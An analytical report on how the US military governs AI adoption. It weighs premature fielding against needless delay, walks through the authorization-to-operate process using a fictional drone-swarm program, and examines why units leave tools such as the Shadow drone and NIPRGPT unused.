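# Governing military AI without blocking its adoption

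## What military AI oversight is for and what it costs

Oversight of military AI consists of the approvals, tests and reviews an armed force requires before soldiers and analysts use an AI tool, and the checks people make on its output afterwards. It exists to keep out tools that leak secrets, give wrong answers or lead someone to fire on the wrong target. It also takes time and skilled staff, and during a review the unit that asked for the tool works without it or finds a substitute.

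Most of the public evidence comes from the United States. The Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, ordered a rapid expansion of AI in 2026. It has been arguing with senators, outside experts and one of its own suppliers over how much checking to keep. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

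### The tools and the checks

Those uses fall roughly into three kinds. The first is the office assistant, a general-purpose chatbot that drafts, summarizes and searches. The Pentagon's is GenAI.mil, which offers commercial language models to staff. The AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in January aims to give these models to the department's three million civilian and military personnel, at every level of classification (Department of War, 2026).

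A decision-support tool finds, ranks or recommends while a person decides. Maven, a flagship Pentagon project since 2017, picks out objects in imagery and video and flags unusual activity for analysts. Its role has since grown. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran.

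An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The Patriot air-defense battery is an old example. In automatic mode, it fires at incoming threats unless the crew steps in. People use the term loosely, and a July 2026 contributor to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, complained that it has no settled meaning. Some drones in Ukraine can finish their flight alone when jamming cuts the radio link, but they fall outside the definition used here because the pilot has already picked the target. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), which draws on interviews and the author's service as an Army aviation officer, found that unmanned systems in Ukraine still need at least one human pilot.

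Before a tool reaches its users, it usually has to pass a security authorization, which is meant to catch software that would let an intruder into a military network or let data out. The process ends when a senior official, called the authorizing official, formally accepts the security risk of running the system for a given mission. This decision is called an authorization to operate (ATO). Carroll (2026) explains in *Outpaced*, a study of the process written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that officials assess people, procedures and technology together, so the same program currently needs a separate authorization when a different unit uses it for a different job.

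Testing and evaluation is meant to catch tools that do not work, or that fail dangerously, under realistic conditions. Kane and Chaudhry insist on separating it from security authorization, because a model can be safe for the network and still be bad at its job. In 2024 trials by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The software has changed since, so these results do not show how accurate Maven is now, but a security review would not have revealed the gap. Testing is expensive. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that it takes 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons.

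Legal and policy review is meant to catch tools, or planned uses of them, that would break the law of war, privacy law or the Department of Defense's own rules. For weapons, the main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. According to the department's summary of the revision, designers must leave commanders and operators able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the weapon must be shown to work under realistic conditions. The directive is meant to guard against unintended engagements, in which force damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and unexpected battlefield situations among the possible causes.

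Human review during use is meant to catch individual wrong outputs that earlier checks missed. Before a commander approves a strike, US targeting doctrine calls for positive identification of the target, an estimate of the harm to civilians weighed against military necessity, and a legal review. These steps take minutes or hours, while the other checks take months. Pilots told Steckler of waiting five minutes for clearance to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Allies word the requirement differently. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional site, the British formula is "context-appropriate human involvement", while NATO's principles call for clear human responsibility. Neither phrase specifies how long a person must spend on the review or what they must examine.

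Few tools need every check at full depth. A chatbot that summarizes personnel regulations needs a security authorization and hardly needs a targeting lawyer.

### Two errors

Oversight can go wrong through premature fielding, which means letting through a tool that fails. The Army issued untested body armor in the early 2000s, and marines in Vietnam had to rely on a hurriedly fielded M-16 rifle that was highly prone to failure. The case that writers on AI cite most is the Patriot. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. A Defense Science Board task force later found that once the system's assumptions stopped holding, its operators had no way to question the sensor data. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Patriot had decades of testing behind it. This makes the newer and less tested language models look worse, but it also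 means that testing the machine was not enough, because the failure lay partly in what the crews had learned to expect of it.

Oversight can also make the opposite error and needlessly delay a tool that would have helped. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that faulty software had led to civilian deaths while "critical fixes" awaited authorization. This is one person's belief, and it is hard to check because someone would have to show that the fixes worked, that they would have arrived in time and that the people using the software would have acted differently.

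Ukraine judged delay to be the deadlier risk and cut testing and approval for unmanned systems from one or two years before 2022 to as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that nobody worried about failures: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Steckler thinks this works because the drones are cheap and plentiful and a person flies each one. A targeting system that serves a whole theater is harder to stop using.

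Needless delay seldom leaves a record, partly because nothing visibly happens. A downed Tornado leads to an inquiry, but a tool that spent the same year in review leaves, at most, a unit that worked more slowly or a loss that everyone blames on the enemy. No one seems to keep the underlying figures either. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for baseline data on how long authorizations take and found no benchmarks for the whole process or any stage of it. Estimates therefore vary. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Naval Postgraduate School symposium paper, gives three to six months or longer, while Kane and Chaudhry give twelve to eighteen months for a single authorization. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has spoken of up to two years, according to the trade outlet GovCIO. They may be timing different things, since Carroll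 notes that practitioners do not agree on where the process starts or ends.

Career incentives have the same effect. Steckler describes a bureaucracy in which each cost overrun or program failure brought new rules, and promotion rewards avoiding failure more than unexpected success. An authorizing official is accountable for the security risk of a system that gets approved, but it is much harder to say who is accountable for keeping a system out.

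Premature fielding isn't always noticed, though. Sullivan (2026), a law professor at West Point, argues in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* that errors in military AI tend to stay hidden: it is often impossible to find out who was in a building, classification keeps outsiders from the data, and institutions reward reports of success. Military researchers traced about half of the civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification, before AI tools sped up the search for targets. Kane and Chaudhry say that nobody inside or outside the program can tell how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran campaign were correct. The imbalance between recorded and unrecorded errors is therefore sharp for a missile that hits a friendly aircraft, but much weaker for software that recommends targets.

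The two errors can also occur together. Delay can itself be a security failure when a known flaw stays in a running system because the repaired version is waiting for approval. Carroll finds that reformers, who at first wanted better security, came to treat slow approval as one of the risks.

### The American policy line since 2020

The Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, after an advisory panel, the Defense Innovation Board, consulted experts and the public for 15 months. According to *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. This means people must remain answerable for what the tool does, take steps against unintended bias, understand how it was built, test it for defined uses and be able to switch it off. The principles cover office software as well as weapons.

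In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense reaffirmed the department's AI ethical principles and added six "foundational tenets" for putting them into practice (Department of Defense, 2021). The tenets cover governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition lifecycle, requirements validation, the Responsible AI ecosystem of allies, industry and universities, and the workforce. Warfighter trust matters most here. To build it, the department promised soldiers training and tools that deserved their trust, supported by a testing framework, real-time monitoring and a channel for user feedback.

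The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway followed in 2022 and broke the tenets into 64 lines of effort. Responsible AI is the Pentagon's name for its approach to safe, lawful and trustworthy AI. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads on policy, and the military services and defense agencies carry out most of it. According to GAO's summary, the Pathway's rationale was that trust would overcome hesitancy and so speed adoption.

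Courtney describes the January 2026 strategy as "a complete shift from principles to timelines". It set deadlines for fielding new models and created a board that can waive rules. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) observed that the strategy does not include the ethical principles, though Hegseth did not explicitly rescind the older policy on human control. The principles survive on paper, and in October 2026 GAO still described Responsible AI as the department's way of implementing them.

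President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5, 2026. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and lists both adoption and assurance among its four pillars. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09.

### Three views of what oversight does to speed

Hegseth's strategy states most plainly the view that delay is now the greater risk: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment here means the fit between what a model does and what its users intend. The argument is that military AI is a race, and because commercial models improve every few months, a force using last year's model has already lost ground. Hegseth wants officials to weigh such tradeoffs "as if we were at war". But nobody has measured how much harm delay does, and the record of failures is incomplete,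 so the claim that one risk outweighs the other is a judgment. Steckler also gives a reason to doubt that speed leads to victory. AI greatly increased the pace of American strikes on Iran, but in Steckler's assessment this did not produce strategic success.

Kane and Chaudhry argue that assurance, meaning evidence that a tool works as its makers claim, makes adoption fast. "Systems operators don't trust get bypassed in the field," they write, and a commander "only fields what has passed a test they trust." Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but the Pentagon reasoned the same way in 2021 and 2022, and GAO repeated the argument in October 2026. Kane and Chaudhry would speed up security authorization for models that change often, but would not relax the separate check on whether the model can do the job.

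Much depends on whether operators' trust follows the evidence. The aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on a tool as much as its reliability at the task warrants. The Patriot crews trusted too much, which is the opposite of the problem this view predicts. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, could let a poorly tested but fluent language model spread quickly. Weak assurance would then lead to overuse, which would look like success in adoption figures.

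Others want some limits fixed in law even if that delays adoption. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The same month, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the coming rewrite of Directive 3000.09, asking what would mitigate the risks if the new version compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). Human Rights Watch (2023) had already called the existing directive "an inadequate response" to autonomous weapons, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres has repeatedly urged a ban on lethal ones. Sullivan proposes that the law of armed conflict govern design choices in high-stakes systems, so that a tool is "lawful by default" before anyone points it at a target.

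Part of the case for statute is that a department can change its own policy quickly and without public notice. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. The new text, which Bloomberg obtained and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carried, describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official, asked about the revision, said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine also includes an argument against any fixed limit, which is that the speed of future warfare and what adversaries build "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems."

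## How a tool gets permission to run on a military network

The requirement for a security authorization comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, a 2014 law that makes the head of each agency and its chief information officer responsible for protecting the agency's systems and data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's technical standards, turned the law into a procedure, the Risk Management Framework. The Pentagon's chief information officer delegates approval power to the services and combatant commands, which assign it to authorizing officials by mission or technology. Outside firms may assess a system, but only a government official may accept the risk of running it.

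Carroll follows a fictional program through the whole procedure, drawing on accounts from authorizing officials, program managers and contractors. A manager at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, wants to field a commercial swarm of AI-enabled drones. Units in the Air Force, Army and Navy are waiting for it. The swarm also uses raw intelligence data, so the intelligence agencies have a say.

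| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an official | A description of the system, its users and its data | An official with the authority and the time to take it on |
| 0. Prepare | That official's rules, templates and portals | A list of what the program has to show |
| 1. Categorize | The kinds of information the system handles | An impact level, which sets how strict the requirements are |
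| 2. Select controls | The impact level and NIST's catalog | The security controls that apply |
| 3. Implement | The selected controls | Working safeguards and written evidence of them |
| 4. Assess | The evidence, interviews and sometimes the system itself | An assessor's findings |
| 5. Authorize | The complete package | Approval for one to three years, a refusal or a request for more |
| 6. Monitor | Scans and records of changes | Reports to the official, and eventually a new review |

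### Finding someone to ask

The manager first has to find the right authorizing official, but nobody publishes a list of these officials and what they cover, and the units that want the swarm do not know which one is theirs. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, for fields such as aircraft, finance, logistics and civil engineering. The swarm could go to the Air Force official for aircraft because it flies, or to the Army official for security forces because it will guard bases. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs shared networks, might take it because every service could use the command software. The Navy's official for research and development might also take it, since no one has yet accepted the swarm for operations.

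Other parts of the department have one official for everything. *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be Prepared to Answer*, a 2023 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported that most components worked this way. The study draws on dozens of interviews with current and former officials, allies and people in industry.

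Programs look for any authorizing official who has time, a practice insiders call "authorizing official shopping". They also have a reason to prefer an official known for asking less, so secrecy about who approves what makes the review weaker as well as slower. Officials tend to attend first to established programs with steady funding, and a young company they have never dealt with competes for their remaining time. At least one real Defense Innovation Unit program faced a backlog of more than a year. In Carroll's example, the search takes months and ends with an Air Force official whose authority covers at least one of the swarm's missions.

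Next the manager has to learn what this official wants. The forms are on internal portals that need separate credentials, which take weeks or months to get. Some offices keep unclassified paperwork on classified networks, and some mark blank templates as controlled information. The manager is also preparing for a second official. One of the two wants fixed templates uploaded by hand, while the other wants a live connection to a monitoring service and sends assessors to read the code.

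The contract was signed long before the program knew the security requirements, so it could not specify the work. In 2021 GAO looked at five weapon programs and found that three had awarded contracts without cybersecurity process requirements. Some contracts simply told the company to comply with the Risk Management Framework, and contractors complained that this did not tell them what the government wanted. Once the program learns the actual requirements, it has to modify the contract and take money from the features it planned to build.

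### From category to decision

Categorizing the system is slower than it should be because the categories leave room for interpretation. Impact levels 4 and 5 both cover sensitive unclassified information, but level 5, which is stricter and more expensive, applies to "national security systems". Some guidance lets commanders decide whether a system is important enough to count, and they tend to decide that theirs is. The swarm's contractor needs an unclassified copy of the system for development, which requires its own authorization, and nobody can tell the manager whether that copy counts as a national security system. Moving up a level halfway through is more disruptive than starting at the higher one, so the manager picks level 5 to be safe.

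NIST's catalog holds over 1,000 controls, and several hundred apply to most military and intelligence systems. NIST never meant agencies to treat the catalog as a checklist. MeriTalk's 2026 trade-press report *OMB NIST Push Changes to Speed ATO Approvals Across Agencies* cites Pillitteri of NIST, who says agencies should fit the controls to the mission and that with a strong mission need "you could do an ATO very quickly". In practice each approving official cares most about some subset of the controls but rarely writes down which ones. The program manager asks to do the critical controls first, get approval and add the rest in later releases. The official replies that all several hundred apply and wants them all in place before approval, fearing that the program will stop spending on security once it is approved. The fear is reasonable, because withholding approval is the official's only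 real leverage.

Some programs avoid much of this because an application designed for one of the department's shared platforms can inherit more than 80 percent of its controls from the platform. But a drone swarm runs largely on its own hardware in the field, far from any such platform.

Implementing the controls means installing safeguards such as firewalls and encryption, writing rules for who may use the system, and documenting all of it. Software can generate much of the evidence and keep it current. The swarm's manager chooses static documents anyway, because the assessor probably won't know the automated tools and an unfamiliar format could cause more delay. The documents are accurate when the contractor writes them but may be out of date by the time the package reaches the front of the queue.

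The assessor then has one to two weeks to read the documents, interview staff and check that the system matches its description. The assessment can be anything from a phone call to a physical audit. A good assessor can use that freedom to find out what matters, but few people understand the threats, the software and the mission all at once. Carroll reports that assessors routinely ask for documents about physical hardware when the software runs in a cloud. This is called "compliance theater", where the checklist is completed but the real risks go unexamined. In the example, the engineers and the assessor need a month to finish.

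The package then waits for an authorizing official, often a general or a civilian of similar rank, who may answer for hundreds of systems with a handful of staff and cannot know them all well. A package that looks complete and familiar therefore has a better chance of approval, regardless of how secure the system is. The swarm's package comes back after some months because it lacks a document that nobody had told the manager to include. The manager adds it, resubmits and waits again. The approval, when it comes, lasts one year. Officials can grant three, but the program has funding for only one, and the official doubts that anyone will maintain the security after that.

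### After the approval

The approval describes the system as it was on a particular day. The drones soon need patches and new features that operators have requested. The rules require "significant" changes to go back to the official but do not define the word, and the official's staff have no time for a reassessment. The manager can install the update and hope nobody objects, or hold it for months while operators go without it.

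Government rules have required continuous monitoring since 2014, but Carroll finds that programs and officials rarely achieve it. It takes money and staff, and many officials just review the system again when its approval expires. Aaron Weis, then the Navy's chief information officer, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that a program does an enormous amount of paperwork, gets a three-year approval and then leaves the system alone until it is no longer secure. Some programs now hold continuous authorizations, which let them release updates under agreed conditions, but these do little to shorten the wait for the first approval.

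The Army also wants the swarm. Its official reviews the Air Force package, dislikes the format, values different controls and declines to approve it. This is common because officials seldom have a reason to rely on one another's work. The intelligence data needs another authorization under separate rules. Even within one service, developers usually build software on one network and operate it on another, and a different official approves it for each. The department is merging some of its networks, but MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks to Modernize IT Beyond Network Consolidation* reported in December 2026 that roughly 15 common-use networks still had to move into the shared one. Until they do, each new customer adds to the number of approvals needed.

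One way to avoid the process is to keep the tool off the military network. Task Force 59, a Navy unit that the Fifth Fleet used to bring in drones and AI quickly, bought data from its suppliers and let them keep many of the sensors. The algorithms ran on commercial cloud servers, and information flowed one way, into the military network. CSIS reports that this removed the need for an authorization. But this also meant that the commercial systems could hardly connect to the Navy's own, which mostly run on classified networks. The drone swarm could not use this approach because it has to receive classified intelligence as well as send data out.

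### How long it takes

There is no official baseline for how long approval takes, so every figure is an estimate. Carroll's longest estimate comes from a cybersecurity firm that has carried out these assessments for several federal organizations since 2016. In the firm's internal survey of 20 projects, timelines ran up to 36 months. More than half the projects lost time waiting for credentials or portal access. For projects that took over a year, the reasons given included unclear or inaccessible expectations. The 36-month figure is a maximum from one firm's clients, who may have hired help because their cases were hard.

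The other estimates are shorter. CSIS reports that experts at the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government, estimated 6 to 18 months across federal agencies, and that some people thought more than 18 months was typical for AI in the Defense Department. An official at the Department of Agriculture told MeriTalk that the federal average was 210 days and that the department had cut some approvals to two months. Neither the 6-to-18-month range nor the 210-day average is specific to the military, and there is no explanation of when the 210 days begin.

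The reported wait for approval depends heavily on when counting starts. Program managers count from the award of the contract, contractors from the day they receive clear requirements, and authorizing officials from the arrival of a complete package. For the drone swarm, the official could truthfully report a wait of some months and the manager a wait of well over a year. Claims such as "ATO in a day" have the same problem. Carroll found that nearly all of them describe programs that already had an approval, a relationship with an official and the automation to produce evidence.

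Based on this evidence, a first approval for an unfamiliar commercial product probably takes more than six months and could take two or three years. Practitioners told Carroll that the early stages, from finding an official to choosing controls, take a disproportionate share of that time. The chart Carroll made from their accounts is only illustrative. A House subcommittee's draft of next year's defense bill, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would require the CDAO to start tracking how long it takes to evaluate, authorize, deploy and update AI systems on the department's shared platforms. The goal would be to field new models within 30 days of their public release. The draft covers only those platforms, so it would again exclude the swarm.

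### Who pays for a delay

The authorizing official answers to the chief information officer under a law meant to prevent breaches, not to get tools delivered on time. Asking for another document is legally safe for the official, whose budget does not pay for the extra work. One interviewee told CSIS that authorizing officials can damage their careers far more easily by wrongly approving a tool than by wrongly rejecting one.

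The Pentagon deliberately keeps security authority under the chief information officer and buying authority under a separate under secretary, so that program managers in a hurry cannot overrule the people guarding the network. The others involved have little reason to push for security themselves, so if the official who approves a tool did not insist on it, probably no one would. Program managers have to deliver on time and within budget, and the only visible result of good security is that no disaster happens. Contractors earn money for features. Users are far more likely to suffer from slow or broken software than from a cyberattack, so they tend to see security settings as a nuisance.

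No one in this arrangement has to weigh the two harms against each other. Managers can also blame the wait on the official's queue, officials can blame incomplete packages, and contractors can blame changing requirements. Congress has begun to put some pressure on officials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the law sets mandatory timelines for authorizing officials, but only for cloud-hosted platforms, services and applications.

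Incentives may also explain why better guidance has not helped much. In *Continuous delivery, continuous advantage*, Kroger (2026) argues that the Risk Management Framework is "slow by misuse" and would work well if people followed it as NIST intended. Kroger, the former intelligence officer Carroll quotes on fixes stuck on a shelf, now works at Rise8, a software company with an interest in the subject. The diagnosis fits what NIST says about tailoring, but an official who drops a control from the list takes a personal risk to save someone else's time, and a clearer manual would not change that.

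### Why AI models fit the paperwork badly

Security paperwork depends on someone being able to describe what a program does and how. A trained model's behavior depends on a very large set of numbers produced by training, which its makers cannot fully explain. In the swarm example, the assessor asks the engineers for documents that would be meaningless or impossible to produce for this kind of software. To judge the model properly, the assessor would need to examine its training data, how it runs and the points at which its decisions change. People who are good at completing authorization packages rarely have the skills to do this, and Carroll expects AI to widen a skills gap that already exists with ordinary cloud software.

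Models also need frequent retraining. A former official who supported Maven told CSIS that its labeled images suited deserts under clear skies, and that the model performed worse in snow. A unit sent somewhere colder would need an updated model, and the update might have to go through approval again. Delays can begin before a model is built, because developers need authorization for their development environment if they want to use military data. CSIS found that permission to install TensorFlow, a free, widely used toolkit for building AI models, could take months of expert work and would probably not cover later versions. By contrast, two volunteer engineers in Ukraine built and fielded a tool for spotting camouflaged targets in weeks.

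New security rules are starting to suit AI better. The 2026 defense law requires an AI security policy covering hazards such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, effective September 2026, for department developers who write proprietary software with AI help. They may use only services that are formally authorized and meet the requirements in an AI-specific guide, and they must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. An assessor could do more with that record than with a diagram of a server room. But the law adds its AI policy to the existing security frameworks, and the instruction also requires authorization for the automated pipelines that build and deliver software, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated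 Mission Software Policy*. Unless officials drop the documents that make no sense for a model, AI programs will face both the old and the new requirements.

### Security paperwork or ethics review?

Ethics review plays almost no part in the delays described here, although people who complain about slow AI adoption often have ethics rules in mind, and the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy left out the department's ethical principles. No step in the authorization assesses whether a use of AI is fair or lawful in war. The swarm's manager loses the time to searching, credentials, templates, documents and two waits in a queue. The security examination takes only a month, including one to two weeks on site.

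The CSIS interviews support this. In its study, CSIS asks program managers six questions, about the mission, data, computing and network access, technical staff, user feedback, and budgets. None is about ethics review. One senior leader with years of experience in AI development said of authorizations to operate (ATOs), "These challenges with ATOs are eating us alive." In a January 2026 speech that Carroll quotes, Hegseth similarly named data sharing, authorizations, testing and contracting as the barriers the department would treat as operational risks. The board he set up to waive requirements therefore has many barriers it can work on without changing ethics policy.

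The CSIS interviews also show that authorization is only part of the problem, since an authorized program could still lack usable data or people to work on it. A senior executive working on AI said that negotiating data rights and data-sharing agreements, inside the department and with companies, took more time than anything else. The study gives similar weight to staff and money. It quotes the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on the subject, as calling the shortage of talent the "single greatest inhibitor" to fielding AI. It also describes an expert with a doctorate who had to write performance reviews every six months for more than 40 direct reports.

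Program managers may not have complained to CSIS about ethics review because hardly anyone was applying the department's ethics principles in a formal review, even though it had adopted them by the time of the interviews. The evidence supports the view that ethics review was not what held programs up, but it doesn't show that a serious review would be quick. If the swarm could choose its own targets, it would also need approval under Directive 3000.09, and Carroll's account of delay covers only the security side.

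### What the process protects

The Defense Department's network consists of some 15,000 classified and unclassified environments, and attackers probe it constantly. They might use an insecure drone swarm to corrupt the data, disable the aircraft or learn where the intelligence came from. Public accounts of damage from insecure military software are scarce, partly for the same reasons that other military failures are hard to see, and the clearest recent losses are in civilian agencies. ProPublica's *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (2026) recounts two attacks in three years that involved Microsoft products. Russian hackers stole sensitive data from several agencies, including the one responsible for the nuclear stockpile, and Chinese hackers got into the email of a cabinet member and other senior officials.

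ProPublica, though, mainly describes a review that failed to stop a doubtful product. FedRAMP, the federal program that vets cloud services for unclassified use, began questioning the security of a Microsoft cloud for sensitive government data in 2020. In late 2024 its reviewers still reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". The program authorized the product anyway, with a warning to agencies that might buy it. The company under review hires and pays the outside firms that help with such assessments. FedRAMP is a civilian program, but military systems can build on the clouds it vets.

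In this case, the review took years and ended in an approval that the reviewers' own findings did not support. That complicates the idea that reviewers always lean toward no, and fits better with another point in Carroll's account, that officials favor what they know. A big supplier that the government already depends on can win approval despite bad paperwork, while the company behind the drone swarm waits months over a missing document. If that is right, the present process delays newcomers without reliably keeping out risky products, and making it stricter would not fix this.

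Kroger thinks officials also make the mistake of not comparing a new version with the one already in use. If the software in the field has 100 known vulnerabilities and an update would cut them to 90, blocking the update because 90 is too many keeps the more vulnerable version in use. This is a strong argument for approving updates, but a much weaker one for a first approval, where the choice is between a swarm with 90 vulnerabilities and no swarm on the network.

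The Defense Innovation Board, which drafted the ethical principles, went further in January 2025. It proposed dropping the compliance requirements that come before authorization, letting vendors compete on performance and making them pay if something went wrong. Carroll rejects this for military and intelligence systems, because a fine cannot recover stolen secrets or undo a lost mission. Carroll would keep an initial assessment but publish what it requires. Each organization would release its list of critical controls and say which officials cover which missions, without naming individuals or revealing how any system is protected. The idea comes from cryptography, where designers publish the algorithm and keep only the key secret.

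With such a list, the swarm's manager could write the critical controls into the call for bids, and companies could price the work before they signed. Carroll rates the change as easy, and it would address the months of searching and guessing that most earlier reforms did not. It would not add authorizing officials, so the manager would still have to ask each one whether there was room in the queue.

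## Why units leave tools unused

An authorization to operate lets a unit run a tool, but the unit may still not use it. People tend to explain this according to what they already think of oversight. Those who want less of it blame the paperwork, while those who want more testing say nobody gave the users a reason to trust the tool. There may also be a more ordinary explanation, such as the tool not helping with the job or rules about its use having removed its benefits.

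The remedy depends on the cause. Faster approvals won't help if the tool is useless, and a good test report won't help if the unit spends its week trying to get credentials. To tell the causes apart, someone has to change one thing and keep everything else the same, or compare two units that differ in only one respect.

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The tool does not help | Trained units with full permission choose something else, while units with a different job keep using it |
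| It is too burdensome to get or keep | Use rises when someone else takes over the paperwork |
| Restrictions degrade it | Units drop the restricted version and keep using a freer one |
| Nobody has shown the unit when to trust it | Use rises after training or test results |

Public cases rarely come with such a comparison. Most consist of one person's account, so the diagnosis leans on the reason that person gave.

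### A drone the crews left behind

The best-documented case is the RQ-7 Shadow, a reconnaissance drone. It has little to do with modern AI, but it is Steckler's main example of what happens when headquarters picks an unmanned system that does not suit the units receiving it. In 2014 the Army began putting Shadows and Apache attack helicopters under one command. The drones were supposed to find and mark targets so that the Apaches could fire from behind cover.

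Pairing Shadow drones with Apache helicopters worked badly. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not cope with wind and rain that Apaches flew through. Apache crews, already overloaded, had to deal with problems in the connection between the two aircraft while flying. Units started deploying to combat without their Shadows. One company commander explained that his unit already had "more reliable and lethal" reconnaissance aircraft in the country. The Army kept the program going until 2025.

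Infantry brigades had flown the same drone for years in a different job, as an intelligence aircraft. Jim Lollar, a former Shadow operator who saw it move from the infantry to aviation, told Steckler that the infantry considered it a "valued asset" and the aviators "just a liability". Pairing helicopters with drones also seems to have worked in Iraq in 2006, when a task force teamed Apaches with a mix of armed and unarmed drones. A.T. Ball, who commanded the aviation brigade involved, said mission success rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. Those figures may be too favorable, since they come from a commander assessing their own project.

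Paperwork probably contributed to the Shadow drone's unpopularity, although the company commander did not give it as the reason. A typical Army aviation drone flight needs an approved schedule, a risk assessment, a mission brief and several inspections.

Headquarters was slow to react. The Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing, and was still publishing papers praising the idea in 2024, months after announcing it would end the program. Steckler adds that junior leaders had no good way to report that something didn't work. A program can therefore look successful in official accounts while crews leave its aircraft behind.

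### A postponed update and drones without doctrine

In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Houthi militants from Yemen, the captain of a warship put off installing an AI-based software update. A defense official who works on AI told Steckler that the captain was unsure about using the system in combat. Steckler attributes the captain's hesitation to a lack of training and doctrine (official guidance on how to fight with a system).

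The story is secondhand, and it leaves out the ship, the software and what happened afterwards. Many captains would refuse to change any software during a fight. It would help to know whether this one accepted ordinary updates in the same months, and whether the AI update was installed once the crew had practiced with it. The captain may also have been right to wait, with missiles in the air and no experience of the new software.

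The Replicator Initiative fits the same explanation less well than it seems to. The Pentagon launched it in 2023 to field several thousand cheap drones within 18 to 24 months. By August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, most of them Switchblades at roughly $100,000 each. The drones came with no new doctrine and no changes to how units were organized, so soldiers had to work out for themselves how to use them. Steckler expects troops to distrust systems that arrive this way, but describes no unit that refused to use them. If a unit did leave its Switchblades unused, the cause would be hard to identify, because the same model had already performed poorly against jamming in Ukraine.

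### The chatbots before GenAI.mil

The military's early chatbots are a good place to check whether paperwork drives users away from tools they already have. The Air Force offered NIPRGPT, and the Army had an experimental tool called CamoGPT. Ask Sage, a commercial product founded by a former Air Force chief software officer, gave users access to a range of language models. All three lost ground in 2025 and early 2026, but headquarters drove the decline in each case.

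NIPRGPT comes closest to being a tool lost to paperwork. It had an authorization to operate, according to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025), but the Army blocked it. Chiulli, the Army official who made the decision, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the aim was a governance framework for using AI in real operations, beyond experiments: "We were trying to make sure we had the guardrails in place". Army users lost a working tool because one service's approval did not satisfy another. But they did not choose to stop using it, and weeks later the Army released a replacement, its own Enterprise LLM Workspace, which runs on Ask Sage.

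CamoGPT gained users because the Army had no service-wide platform, and it went back to being a research project once the Workspace existed (DefenseScoop, 2026). GenAI.mil then displaced the other tools. The Pentagon launched it on December 9, 2025, and the Air Force closed NIPRGPT on December 31, calling it a "pathfinder" that had shown what generative AI could do, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. By early February, five of the six service branches had adopted GenAI.mil as their standard platform and sidelined Ask Sage. BigBear had agreed to buy Ask Sage for $250 million weeks before the launch. This account comes from *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?* by Hunterbrook, which has ties to an investment firm.

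When NIPRGPT closed, its users lost their chat histories and workspaces. Defcros News' *Air Force to Decommission NIPRGPT Generative AI Platform by December 31* reports that the platform had more than 700,000 users, but this is a minor site and the number needs better support. Uploaded files did not transfer automatically, and DefenseScoop reported that the Air Force had provided no tool for exporting them. Someone who had spent months building a routine around NIPRGPT had about three weeks to save it. That person might reasonably put less effort into the next official tool, though nobody seems to have checked whether this happened.

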